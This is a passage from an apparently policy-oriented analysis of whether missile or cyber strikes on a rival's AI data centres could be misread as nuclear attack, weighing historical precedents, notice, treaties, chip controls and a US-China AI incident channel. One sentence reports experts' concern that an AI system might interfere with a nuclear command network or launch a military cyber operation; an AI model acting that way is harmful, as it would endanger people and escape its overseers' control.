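Advance warning would have ruined many of the original prompt strike missions, because the targets could have moved. A data centre can't move, so an attacker would lose less by announcing a strike on one than the prompt strike planners would have, though how much it lost would depend on the length of the warning.

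| Length of warning | How it might arise | What the victim could do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 30 minutes | The attacker calls as it launches gliders | Shelter staff, alert air defences, send out a last copy of the model weights |
| About 3 hours | The attacker calls as it launches cruise missiles | Also evacuate the sites and attack the ships that fired |
| A day | The attacker gives notice on the 1988 pattern | Also scatter its aircraft and mobile nuclear missiles, or strike first |
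| Weeks | The attacker issues an ultimatum, or the victim sees its forces gathering | Also remove chips and move research to other sites |

Model weights are the easiest thing to save. Sending the weights of a trillion-parameter model over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes. A careful developer would already have made copies, so a short warning would change little.

Chips take longer to save but matter more. Suppose a strike without warning would destroy 90% of a country's compute, but a few weeks' notice would let engineers move another 10% of its chips and power them up elsewhere. The country would then keep 20% of its compute instead of 10%. If better software makes training six times more efficient each year, the 2025 estimate in Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper, the country would regain its old training capacity in about 11 months rather than 15.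 At the threefold rate in Ho's earlier paper, it would need about 18 months rather than 25. Either way, notice would cut about 30% from the delay that the attacker was risking a war to achieve.

A large American campaign could not be much of a surprise, because China would have seen the United States assembling missiles for weeks. The attacker could still hide the hour, and perhaps the target. Revealing the hour would help Chinese air defences and expose the American ships and aircraft that had to fire first.

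How much a call would help the victim also depends on the weapon. Satellites would detect a glider's launch anyway, so a call at launch would reveal little beyond the target. Cruise missiles might otherwise go unnoticed, so the same call would give the victim about three hours of warning. An attacker would therefore be more willing to announce the weapons that look most like a nuclear attack than those that look least like one.

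That makes a call at launch the most practical of the remedies. But the victim has to believe it, and a state starting a nuclear war would have good reason to make the same call. Suppose that Chinese leaders think there is a 60% chance that the incoming missiles are nuclear. If they expect any attacker to claim that its warheads are conventional, they learn nothing from the claim and their estimate stays at 60%. If they think that a nuclear attacker would lie only half the time, it falls to 43%. If they fear losing their entire nuclear force, and so think anything above 50% justifies firing, the call could stop them from firing. But a claim that is so easy to make will rarely change their estimate that much, especially when it comes from a government that has just attacked them.

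Earlier notice might be more believable, since an attacker planning to destroy China's nuclear forces would be unlikely to give them a day to scatter. But China would then scatter its forces, and American officers could mistake this precaution for the start of an attack. Notice would move some of the danger from the minutes after launch to the day before.

A day would also give the victim time to use whatever it had built. If the attacker was right that the AI project was close to producing a decisive weapon, the threatened government might try to use it before it was finished.

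A US glider on its way to China might also worry Russia, so Washington would want to tell Moscow in advance that Russia was not the target. But Russia has helped China build its missile-warning system and would probably pass the message on to Beijing.

Measures that both sides agreed to in calm times would avoid most of this, because they would not reveal when an attack was coming. American officials could let Chinese inspectors confirm that Dark Eagle's gliders have no nuclear version, and the two militaries could set up a communication channel and learn to trust its messages through tests. These would be the most useful remedies for a strike on an AI project, but they need the cooperation of the threatened state.

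China has some reason to cooperate, because it would suffer as much as anyone from a nuclear war that began by mistake, and the notice it gave in 2024 suggests that it cares about avoiding one. But it also knows that fear of such a mistake helps protect it from attack. Acton thinks China is the most likely of the three big nuclear powers to be using ambiguity as a deterrent already, although he calls the evidence far from definitive. If Beijing agreed to inspections and hotlines that made an American strike on Chinese data centres safer to launch, it would be helping to remove one of Washington's best reasons not to launch it.

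## Would leaders carry out the threat against a nuclear-armed rival?

Acton wrote in 2020 that mistaking a weapon's warhead after launch was almost wholly theoretical. Few relevant cases existed then. India had become the first nuclear-armed state to bomb the undisputed territory of another only the year before. Since then, Russia has fired missiles that can carry nuclear warheads; Ukraine, India and Iran have struck nuclear-armed states; and the United States has gone to war with Iran twice. A government wondering whether a rival would bomb its data centres can look at what leaders did in these cases, and at two occasions when leaders considered attacking a nuclear programme but held back.

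### Russia's Oreshnik launches

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired an Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. According to CSIS's *Oreshnik*, the missile flew about 800 km in some 15 minutes, probably on an unusually high path, and then released six warheads. Ukrainian officials at first took it for an intercontinental missile.

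The Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia's nuclear risk reduction centre had sent its American counterpart an automatic message 30 minutes before the launch, according to the German broadcaster DW (2024). The Pentagon confirmed that it had received brief notice through those channels. When a reporter asked whether the message had been a warning that this was not a nuclear attack, the Pentagon's spokeswoman answered only that it had come through the nuclear channels. Vladimir Putin said in a televised address that the warhead was non-nuclear, but he spoke after it had landed, The Moscow Times (2024) reported. The Pentagon had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture and did not change its own.

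This was a good test of giving a bystander advance notice. The United States, the nuclear-armed state that might have misread the launch, had half an hour's notice, only one missile to track and no reason to think it was the target.

It is less clear whether Russia gave notice of the later launches. Russia fired an Oreshnik at the Lviv region in January 2026, and FDD's Long War Journal (2026), published by a Washington think tank, could not establish whether Moscow had given notice. Russia fired another on 24 May, at Bila Tserkva near Kyiv. bne IntelliNews' *Russia fires Oreshnik cruise missiles at Kyiv* (2026) states that Russia notified Washington under the 1988 agreement, but the article relies partly on a journalist's inference from earlier alerts. In June, Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Liberty, relayed media reports that Russia had warned the United States of another possible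 launch before 14 June. *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (Mukhina, 2026) still counted only three launches as of 11 September. If the June reports were right, a notice can cover several days and end without a launch, which makes it less useful to an officer interpreting a particular alarm.

Warnings also reached Ukraine. The day before the January launch, the American embassy in Kyiv warned US citizens of a possible significant attack (Euromaidan Press, *US Embassy warned of “significant attack” hours before Russia hit Kyiv*, 2026). The day before the May launch, President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly named the Oreshnik as a likely weapon, citing Ukrainian, American and European intelligence. Nobody outside those governments knows whether the information came from Russia's notices or from watching the launch site. Either way, an attacker that tells a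 third country about a strike should expect the target to hear of it.

Russia seems to have used the Oreshnik missile more to frighten than to destroy. Ukrainian officials said the warheads in January appeared to be inert. Kaja Kallas, the European Union's top diplomat, called the May launch "reckless nuclear-brinkmanship" (Fatimah, 2026, *Russia uses hypersonic Oreshnik missile in Kyiv attack*). Putin had said the first launch was a response to Ukrainian strikes on Russia with Western missiles. Those strikes continued, and Ukraine has since hit Russia much harder with its own weapons. So Putin was willing to carry out this threat three times against a country that could not reply in kind, but it did not make Ukraine hold back.

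### Ukraine's attacks on Russian nuclear forces and industry

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked the aircraft that carry part of Russia's nuclear arsenal. Its security service had smuggled 117 drones into Russia and launched them from containers parked near four air bases, according to StratNews Global. Zelensky said about 40 aircraft were hit. Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reports a US estimate that up to 20 were hit and around 10 destroyed. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* lists the likely losses as seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four Tu-22M3 medium-range bombers and a cargo plane.

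Ukraine gave no notice of its attack, and the White House said it had not known beforehand. Putin told Donald Trump that Russia would have to respond. Five nights later, Russia sent more than 400 drones and some 40 missiles at Ukrainian cities. The attack was very large but similar in kind to those Russia had been making for years. Russia's published doctrine, approved seven months earlier, arguably allowed a much stronger response.

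Nobody could mistake a small drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive for a nuclear weapon, so the attack tested only whether a nuclear power would escalate after losing some of its nuclear forces to conventional weapons. Russia did not, but it lost about a dozen aircraft and kept all its silos and submarines. The year before, Ukrainian drones had damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia that detects incoming ballistic missiles. That attack worried American officials but brought no nuclear response either.

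The closest anyone has come to bombing a nuclear power's strategic industry was in February 2026, when Ukraine fired Ukrainian-made Flamingo cruise missiles at Russia's Votkinsk plant, more than 1,400 km from Ukraine (Oelofse, 2026, *Ukraine strikes missile plant deep inside Russia*). The plant makes the Iskander missiles that Russia fires at Ukraine, as well as intercontinental missiles that can carry nuclear warheads to the United States (Kyiv Independent). Ukraine's General Staff later said the strike had destroyed one workshop (Hromadske, *Ukraine's General Staff verifies Flamingo hit on Russia's Votkinsk plant workshop*). Russia again used only conventional weapons.

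These attacks belong to a long campaign. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) reports that Ukrainian strikes affected around 60% of Russia's oil-refining capacity in November 2026 alone. The campaign has not led to nuclear war, which is evidence that a sustained conventional attack on a nuclear power's economy does not have to end in one.

Ukraine's position was unusual, though. Russia had already invaded it and was bombing its cities every week, so Kyiv had little more to lose from conventional retaliation. It was also fighting for survival without nuclear weapons. An American president who bombed Chinese data centres would be starting a war in peacetime, and Chinese officers fear the American nuclear arsenal.

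Washington's conduct in the Ukraine war is the better guide to whether leaders would carry out the threat. President Biden refused to send American forces to fight in Ukraine, saying in March 2022 that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be the Third World War. For most of the war, his administration also restricted how Ukraine could use American missiles. William Burns, then CIA director, later said there had been a genuine risk that Russia would use nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2022. Ukraine's experience since suggests that Washington may have overestimated the danger, but leaders act on the risks they perceive at the time.

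### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other's territory in May 2025. On 7 May, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck nine sites that it said belonged to militants. Soon after the operation began, India told Pakistan's military that it had not hit army targets. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft and sent drones. By 10 May the two were hitting each other's air bases with missiles, and they agreed to a ceasefire that day.

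Studies by Indian and Pakistani analysts, summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), found that neither country had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had made one, although Trump claimed to have stopped "a nuclear conflict". Pakistan's military did announce a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but the defence minister soon denied that any meeting was planned. Outsiders read the announcement as a signal, but India did not treat it as a threat.

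India and Pakistan have limited the danger in ways that Washington and Beijing have not. Since the early 1990s they have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January under an agreement not to attack them. In 2025 Indian officers publicly denied having hit the Kirana Hills, where many outside analysts think Pakistan stores warheads. In its first message, India also told Pakistan what the strikes were not aimed at, a reassurance that an attacker on AI sites would want to give too. But Pakistan did not accept the distinction and retaliated, and within three days India was attacking the air bases it had at first left alone.

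An accident three years earlier is better evidence on whether a country would misread a missile. On 9 March 2022 India mistakenly launched a BrahMos cruise missile, without a warhead, that crashed in Pakistan. Pakistan's air force tracked it, but India did not explain what had happened until it admitted the mistake two days later. Pakistan waited and then complained, which is how supporters of prompt strike weapons predicted a country would respond to a small, unexplained salvo. However, this was a single missile launched outside a crisis, and it hit nothing of value.

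### Iran and the effect of bombing a weapons programme

The American raid on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 is the best precedent for a strike meant to stop a dangerous project. B-2 bombers dropped fourteen of the largest conventional bombs in the American arsenal. The targets could not move and Israel had already wrecked Iran's air defences, but American planners still chose surprise, giving no notice and sending other B-2s out over the Pacific as a decoy.

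Iran replied the next day by firing 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar. It gave warning first, and Trump publicly thanked it for the warning. During the same twelve-day war, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, an undeclared nuclear power, and Israel answered only with conventional weapons. Israel knew that Iran had no nuclear warheads to put on the missiles.

Assessments of the damage differed widely. Trump said the raid had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency first estimated, in an assessment that leaked within days, that the raid had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA, whose inspectors lost track of more than 400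 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. A little over eight months after the raid, the United States was bombing Iran again. Iran's retaliation was much broader this time and reached Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied the known attacks on nuclear facilities, in war and in peace, to see whether they had delayed the target's programme or discouraged other states from starting one. They found that attacks had delayed some programmes, but that policymakers often overlooked the limits of these successes. In earlier work they found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously consider attacking it, if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The United States and China meet all three conditions to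 some degree. But this research covers programmes in states that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show how far a target's nuclear weapons would deter an attack.

Individual cases show why the successes were limited. In the best-known case, Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq's nuclear effort then grew from about 400 scientists to 7,000, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that the attack had set off a secret weapons programme where no firm one had existed. When the Gulf War began in 1991, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list, but United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty. The US Air Force's own survey of the war concluded that bombing had only inconvenienced Iraq's plans for a bomb, and it was the inspectors who dismantled the programme.

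Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have tried to build another. Israel said nothing about the attack for more than a decade, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so it was under no public pressure to retaliate. A government could not hide the loss of dozens of data centres, with banking and public services failing across the country.

A strike on an AI effort would probably follow Iraq's pattern more than Syria's, because the knowledge and many of the staff would survive and the leadership would have a strong reason to continue in secret. The AI case is more favourable to the attacker than Iran's was. Nobody was racing Iran, so a short delay there was worth less, and advanced chips are harder to replace than centrifuges, which Iran makes itself.

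### Two attacks that leaders decided against

American officials spent much of 1963 and 1964 considering how to stop China from getting the bomb, a debate that William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed from declassified files. In July 1963, President Kennedy was alarmed enough to have his envoy Averell Harriman ask Nikita Khrushchev whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. The Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options from sabotage to air attack.

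In the spring of 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear plants. He thought that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, that bombing would put the plants out of action for perhaps four or five years at best, and that American intelligence might not have found them all. On 15 September President Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would prefer "to have a Chinese test take place than to initiate such action now". They also agreed that the United States would look closely at hitting the nuclear sites if it found itself fighting China for some other reason. China tested its first bomb a month later.

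The planner's doubt about the intelligence was justified. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but fallout from the test showed it had used uranium. A raid on the sites analysts thought most important might have missed the plant that produced the bomb's uranium.

China had no nuclear weapons when Washington considered striking its nuclear program, and a four-year delay would have been longer than almost any estimate for a strike on AI. Washington still held back, mainly because a Chinese bomb did not look like a catastrophe for the United States. Proponents of MAIM would say that superintelligence is different. That may be so, but Kennedy thought the same of the Chinese bomb. Johnson's officials became calmer as they studied what China could do with one, and a government that studied a rival's AI project for a year might too.

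Five years later the Soviet Union considered attacking China, which by then had nuclear weapons. Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol on 2 March 1969, and the two armies fought again on 15 March. The Soviet Union raised the alert level of its missile forces in the Far East for several days. The Carnegie Endowment uses the episode to show how hard such signals are to read, since a state may raise an alert to prepare a launch, frighten its opponent or protect its own weapons.

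On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. He suggested that an attack would remove the Chinese threat for decades. Moscow made similar enquiries elsewhere, and Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told American journalists about them. The Nixon administration signalled that a wider war would deeply concern it.

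The Soviet Union never attacked. Historians disagree about whether it seriously meant to, but the threat had an effect. Michael Gerson, who studied the crisis for the research organisation CNA, argues that Beijing began to believe the threat only after Helms spoke. China's prime minister met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks opened in October. In the meantime, China's leaders prepared for war and left the capital.

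The Soviet threat to attack China in 1969 is the closest historical parallel to a MAIM threat between two nuclear powers. Proponents could take some encouragement from it, since China believed the threat and agreed to talk about the border. But China did not agree to stop its nuclear programme, and it tested two more bombs in the last week of September, while it still feared an attack. The balance was also much more lopsided than it is today, because China had a small arsenal and no missile that could reach Moscow. If the Soviet leadership was not prepared to strike under those conditions, a modern government facing some 620 Chinese warheads has far more reason to hesitate.

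### The retaliation a leader would have to accept

Each time one of the recent attacks in the table struck a nuclear-armed state, that state replied with conventional weapons or did not escalate.

| Attack | Weapon | Could it carry a nuclear warhead? | Notice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia on Ukraine, 2024–26 | Oreshnik missile | Yes | To Washington, 30 minutes before the first launch; later notices uncertain | Condemnation; no American nuclear alert in 2024 |
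| Ukraine on Russian bombers, June 2025 | Small drones | No | None | Large drone and missile attack |
| Ukraine on the Votkinsk plant, February 2026 | Flamingo cruise missiles | No | None known | The conventional war continued |
| India on Pakistan, May 2025 | BrahMos and air-launched missiles | Not according to India | Message after the first strikes | Missiles and drones, then a ceasefire |
| Iran on Israel, June 2025 | Ballistic missiles | Iran had no warheads | None | Conventional air strikes |
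| United States on Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Bombers and cruise missiles | Some of the bombers | None before the 2025 raid | 2025: 14 missiles at one base, with warning; 2026: attacks across the Gulf |

A conventional attack on a nuclear power therefore need not bring a nuclear reply, but that may not reassure a president much. In the earlier example, a strike on a rival's AI made sense only if the chance of nuclear war was below about one in six. If every attack on a nuclear power carried the same independent chance of a nuclear reply, ten attacks without one would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 26%. Ruling out one in six would take 17 such attacks. The attacks in the table are also not comparable with a strike on China or the United States. None was a large salvo by one great power against another's homeland, and none was meant to stop a project that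 the victim thought vital to its future.

Conventional losses would also be high. In CSIS wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, published in 2023, the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and had about 3,200 troops killed in three weeks. A war that began over data centres might be shorter, but China could hit the same bases and ships. Iran, by contrast, could do only limited damage to American forces in 2025, and Washington knew it. No American president has openly ordered the bombing of the Soviet Union, Russia or nuclear-armed China, although there were military reasons to do so during the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Ukraine.

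Bombing Iran twice may not have made American threats more believable in Beijing. Daryl Press, a political scientist who studied how leaders judged their opponents before the Second World War and during the Cold War, found that they paid little attention to whether an opponent had carried out its earlier threats. They looked at its current power and how much it cared about the issue. Other scholars give reputation more weight. If Press is right, China will draw few conclusions from Iran and ask whether the United States has enough missiles and whether it fears Chinese AI more than war. Depleted American missile stocks make the threat less credible until about 2031. Beijing would also look for signs that American leaders believe AI could give a decisive advantage, and so far most have treated AI as an industry to win in.

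In 1964, American officials thought they might bomb China's nuclear sites if the two countries were already at war, and the recent cases mostly fit that pattern. Ukraine had been at war with Russia for years, and the American raid on Iran joined a war that Israel had begun. In a war over Taiwan, with American missiles already hitting the mainland, the president could easily add data centres that served the Chinese armed forces to the target list, having already accepted most of the risk. The Chinese government could believe that threat without slowing its AI work in peacetime, because it could avoid the strikes by staying out of the war.

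## What this implies for a deterrence regime based on sabotage

A conventional strike works best if it is fast, comes without warning and hits many targets at once. A nuclear first strike would have the same features. Slower weapons, a phone call or an ultimatum would help the victim recognise the strike as non-nuclear, but they would also give it time to save what it could.

Of speed, surprise and scale, an attacker could most easily give up speed, which matters little against a data centre. Surprise matters more, because a few weeks' notice might shorten the delay the strikes cause by about 30%. Scale matters most, because destroying a few sites barely slows a country that keeps adding chips. Destroying dozens would probably mean attacking air defences first, as in an attempt to disarm the country. Although an attacker can make each missile look less nuclear, it would struggle to make the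 whole campaign look limited.

Governments that still wanted a deterrent could give up bombing, restrict it to slower weapons, put it under a treaty, change where data centres are located, or rely on economic pressure.

### Hacking and covert sabotage only

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang come close to abandoning the threat of bombing when they call physical strikes probably unnecessary. Congress similarly rejected the conventional Trident, which could have been mistaken for a nuclear missile. Without missile strikes, the threat would also be more mutual, since China can hack American data centres but can't bomb most of them.

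The main doubt is whether hacking would do enough damage. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. Developers keep backups, and hackers often can't reuse a method once the victim discovers it. In the earlier formula, with V at 100 and S at 40, suppose that hacking reduces the racing state's prize by a tenth and does no other harm. Racing would then be the better choice even if a successful attack were certain. If the race were so close that the delay reduced the prize by 70%, the state would stop only if it was at least 86% sure that an attack would come and succeed.

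Covert sabotage can also fail as a deterrent because a government has to suspect sabotage to be deterred by it. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the government doesn't need to know which rival would attack it. But a developer that blames its own engineers for a failed training run loses time and learns nothing about its rivals' resolve.

Hacking would still leave some risk of a nuclear misreading. In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Washington or Beijing could then have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Hackers trying to sabotage a training run would presumably avoid nuclear networks, but the AI projects most worth sabotaging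 are also the most likely to be connected to the armed forces.

### Slow weapons, used with notice

A state could keep the option of bombing but promise to use only slow weapons that have no nuclear version, and to announce the attack. This resembles Acton's 2020 proposals and those of Bunn and Manzo, though those concerned conventional weapons in general. It combines the only remedy that has been deployed, a missile with no nuclear version, with the launch notices that Washington and Moscow already exchange for tests.

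Few weapons are both slow and clearly non-nuclear. The JASSM cruise missile meets both conditions, but a B-52 that launches it can also launch nuclear cruise missiles. Tomahawks meet them only as long as the United States keeps its planned nuclear cruise missile off the ships and submarines that carry Tomahawks. Neither missile would reach China's western data centres from outside Chinese air defences, and China has no slow weapon that can reach the American interior.

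Notice also depends on someone on the other side receiving it and acting in time. According to War on the Rocks, Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. When an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. Chinese officers could act on a written warning without a conversation, but cruise missiles would arrive in about three hours, too soon for an official who needed 12 to decide how to respond.

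If a promise to use only non-nuclear weapons worked, it would lower the risk of nuclear war, which is part of what makes the threat frightening. Suppose the racing state values the prize at 100 and stopping at 40, and expects to keep half the prize after a strike. If it also expects extra harm of 50 from the strike, it stops once it thinks a successful strike is more than 60% likely. If the promise reduces the extra harm to 20, it stops only above 86%. The threat would then deter less unless leaders became much more willing to carry it out. They might become somewhat more willing, but even a non-nuclear strike would still be likely to lead to a war over Taiwan or American bases.

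### Force as the penalty for breaking a treaty

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for a treaty. Under the draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anthropic gives 10^26 operations as an upper bound for most of its 2026 models, which is 100 times the threshold for the ban.

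Under the draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small hidden stock would be of little use unless training methods improved. Without further rules, they would. If they kept improving sixfold a year, then within about 2.6 years a run of 10^24 operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. The draft therefore restricts research as well. Officials would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work and protect whistleblowers.

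A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's Executive Council could call a surprise inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to hand over chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Under the paper's proposal, enforcement is expected to begin with diplomacy and sanctions and, if necessary, go on to other means of disrupting the project. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal included bombing.

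Hendrycks and Khoja reach a similar conclusion. They think wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, and that the threat of sabotage would push them to develop one. Their "more stable forms" of MAIM include verification and enforcement.

A treaty would help meet several conditions for a credible strike. Inspectors would already know where the chips were. A state that had stopped AI research would recover more slowly from losing its chips. Because both sides would have agreed on what was forbidden, the violator would have less trouble guessing why it was under attack.

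The larger benefit of a treaty may be that it makes stopping more attractive. A state that stopped under a treaty would know that its rival had stopped too, and could go on using existing AI. Suppose this raises S, the value of stopping, from 40 to 80. If half the prize survives a strike and the extra harm is 50, the chance of a successful attack needed to deter the state falls from 60% to 20%. With no extra harm, the chance needed is 40%, whereas at S = 40 even an attack certain to succeed would not deter the state. A treaty that rivals trusted could therefore work with much weaker penalties, perhaps including hacking, than MAIM needs without one.

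Like New START, the draft lets each side watch the other with its own satellites, and it models its surprise inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its main weakness is enforcement, as it has always been for arms treaties between nuclear powers. A surprise inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would also run its own verification effort and might well discover that the other was cheating, but its government would then have to decide alone how to respond to another nuclear power, which is the same problem MAIM has. After the United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the INF Treaty, nobody suggested bombing the missile factory, and the United States withdrew from the treaty five years later.

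Force has a mixed record even against weaker states. By November 2026, American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away its nuclear programme had not succeeded, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). If the United States and China agreed to pause frontier AI development, the main penalty for cheating would more likely be that the other side resumed development than that it attacked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused, so neither side could cheat for long before the other resumed development.

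*Demonstrating Restraint* speculates that commitments could be enforced without an attacker. A government could fit its most valuable assets with a mechanism that disables them if it breaks a commitment, such as a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centres. The government could get round this by training new AI systems without the mechanism, so this form of enforcement would also depend on inspection.

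Much of the inspection technology is still immature. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American national laboratory develop it, including mechanisms built into the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make verification much harder. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

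### Remote and declared sites

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres built far from cities to reduce deaths in a strike. The same reasoning supports building them far from missile silos, command posts and warning radars, and having governments declare where the data centres are. The Air Force's plan to base conventional missiles apart from nuclear ones applied the same idea to weapons rather than targets.

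It would work best against ballistic missiles, because the victim can predict where they will land, and much less well against gliders. But ballistic missiles leave more doubt about whether the warhead is nuclear, because most long-range ballistic missiles carry nuclear warheads.

A racing state has little reason to cooperate. If doubt about whether a strike is aimed at data centres or nuclear forces discourages an attack, the state gains by building its data centres close to its nuclear forces. China's policy of putting data centres in its western provinces may unintentionally have that effect. India and Pakistan can exchange lists of nuclear facilities because they have agreed not to attack them, but under MAIM a government would be declaring its AI sites to a rival that was threatening to bomb them. It would probably leave out the most important sites, which become easier to hide as training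 runs need fewer chips.

### Chip controls and economic pressure

Governments do impose export bans, and no warning officer could mistake one for a nuclear attack. Stokes's CNAS report recommends keeping American resources and technology from helping China's AI development. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is still the H200. China has ordered few H200s while it builds up its own chip industry, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks is probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

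Like the few workable remedies for ambiguity, export controls on chips don't need a rival's consent. They are most useful when imposed years before a crisis, since a country close to superintelligence has already installed most of the chips it needs. Only the United States and the allies that make chips and chipmaking equipment can impose them, so China can't use them to restrain American AI.

Controls are harder to use as a deterrent than missiles because the United States already applies them whatever China does about superintelligence, so they give China no reason to hold back. To deter, Washington would have to offer to lift them if China stayed away from the most dangerous projects, which would mean selling chips to the rival it fears. Tightening them also carries risks elsewhere. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the things that could strain the present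 calm between the two countries, and in 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths.

The table sets the five designs against the four conditions for a credible threat. The entries are rough judgements.

| Design | Would it disable the AI effort? | Who could do it? | Could the victim take it for a nuclear attack? | Would leaders go through with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
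| Hacking and covert sabotage only | Probably only slow it | The United States and China | Unlikely, unless it touches military networks | Yes |
| Slow weapons, used with notice | A delay of perhaps one to three years, shorter with long notice | Mainly the United States, against eastern China | Less likely, but the size of the attack would still alarm | Doubtful outside a war |
| Force under a treaty | Longer delay, if research had stopped | The United States and China, against other states | Less likely | Perhaps against weaker states, hardly against each other |
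| Remote, declared sites | No effect of its own; makes sites easier to find | Whoever has the range | Less likely, if the weapon's path is predictable | Slightly more likely |
| Chip controls and sanctions | Slow it, if applied early | The United States and its allies | No | Yes, and they already do |

### The US-China AI channel

Notice, inspections and declared sites all require the two governments to talk about AI, which they have only just begun to do. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Bessent then said that talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors would probably start within four to eight weeks. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which quotes him, proposes a light but formal system for the two governments to notify each other of incidents.

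American officials put a similar idea to China in September, shortly before Xi visited the White House. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments published separate accounts. The American account announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese account referred more loosely to continuing talks, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

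Bessent has since said that the talks should cover how to test AI systems as well as alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, and Bessent reported an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The two sides would also draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

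Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes all this as confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. These steps limit neither side's AI and include no verification or enforcement, so they are much weaker than the MIRI treaty. They were also not designed for announcing an attack. Washington would do better to do that through military channels, where the officers monitoring radar might see the message.

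The channel could still reduce one danger of a regime based on hacking. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, worries that a technical failure might be misread as an attack, and a government whose data centre had failed could ask the other side about it. But a government that was secretly sabotaging the other's training runs would have to lie or refuse to answer, and after a few such episodes nobody would believe the channel in a real emergency. Proponents of MAIM want both sabotage and transparency, but they haven't explained how governments would keep an incident line honest while sabotaging each other covertly.

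### Vague threats and unmistakable strikes

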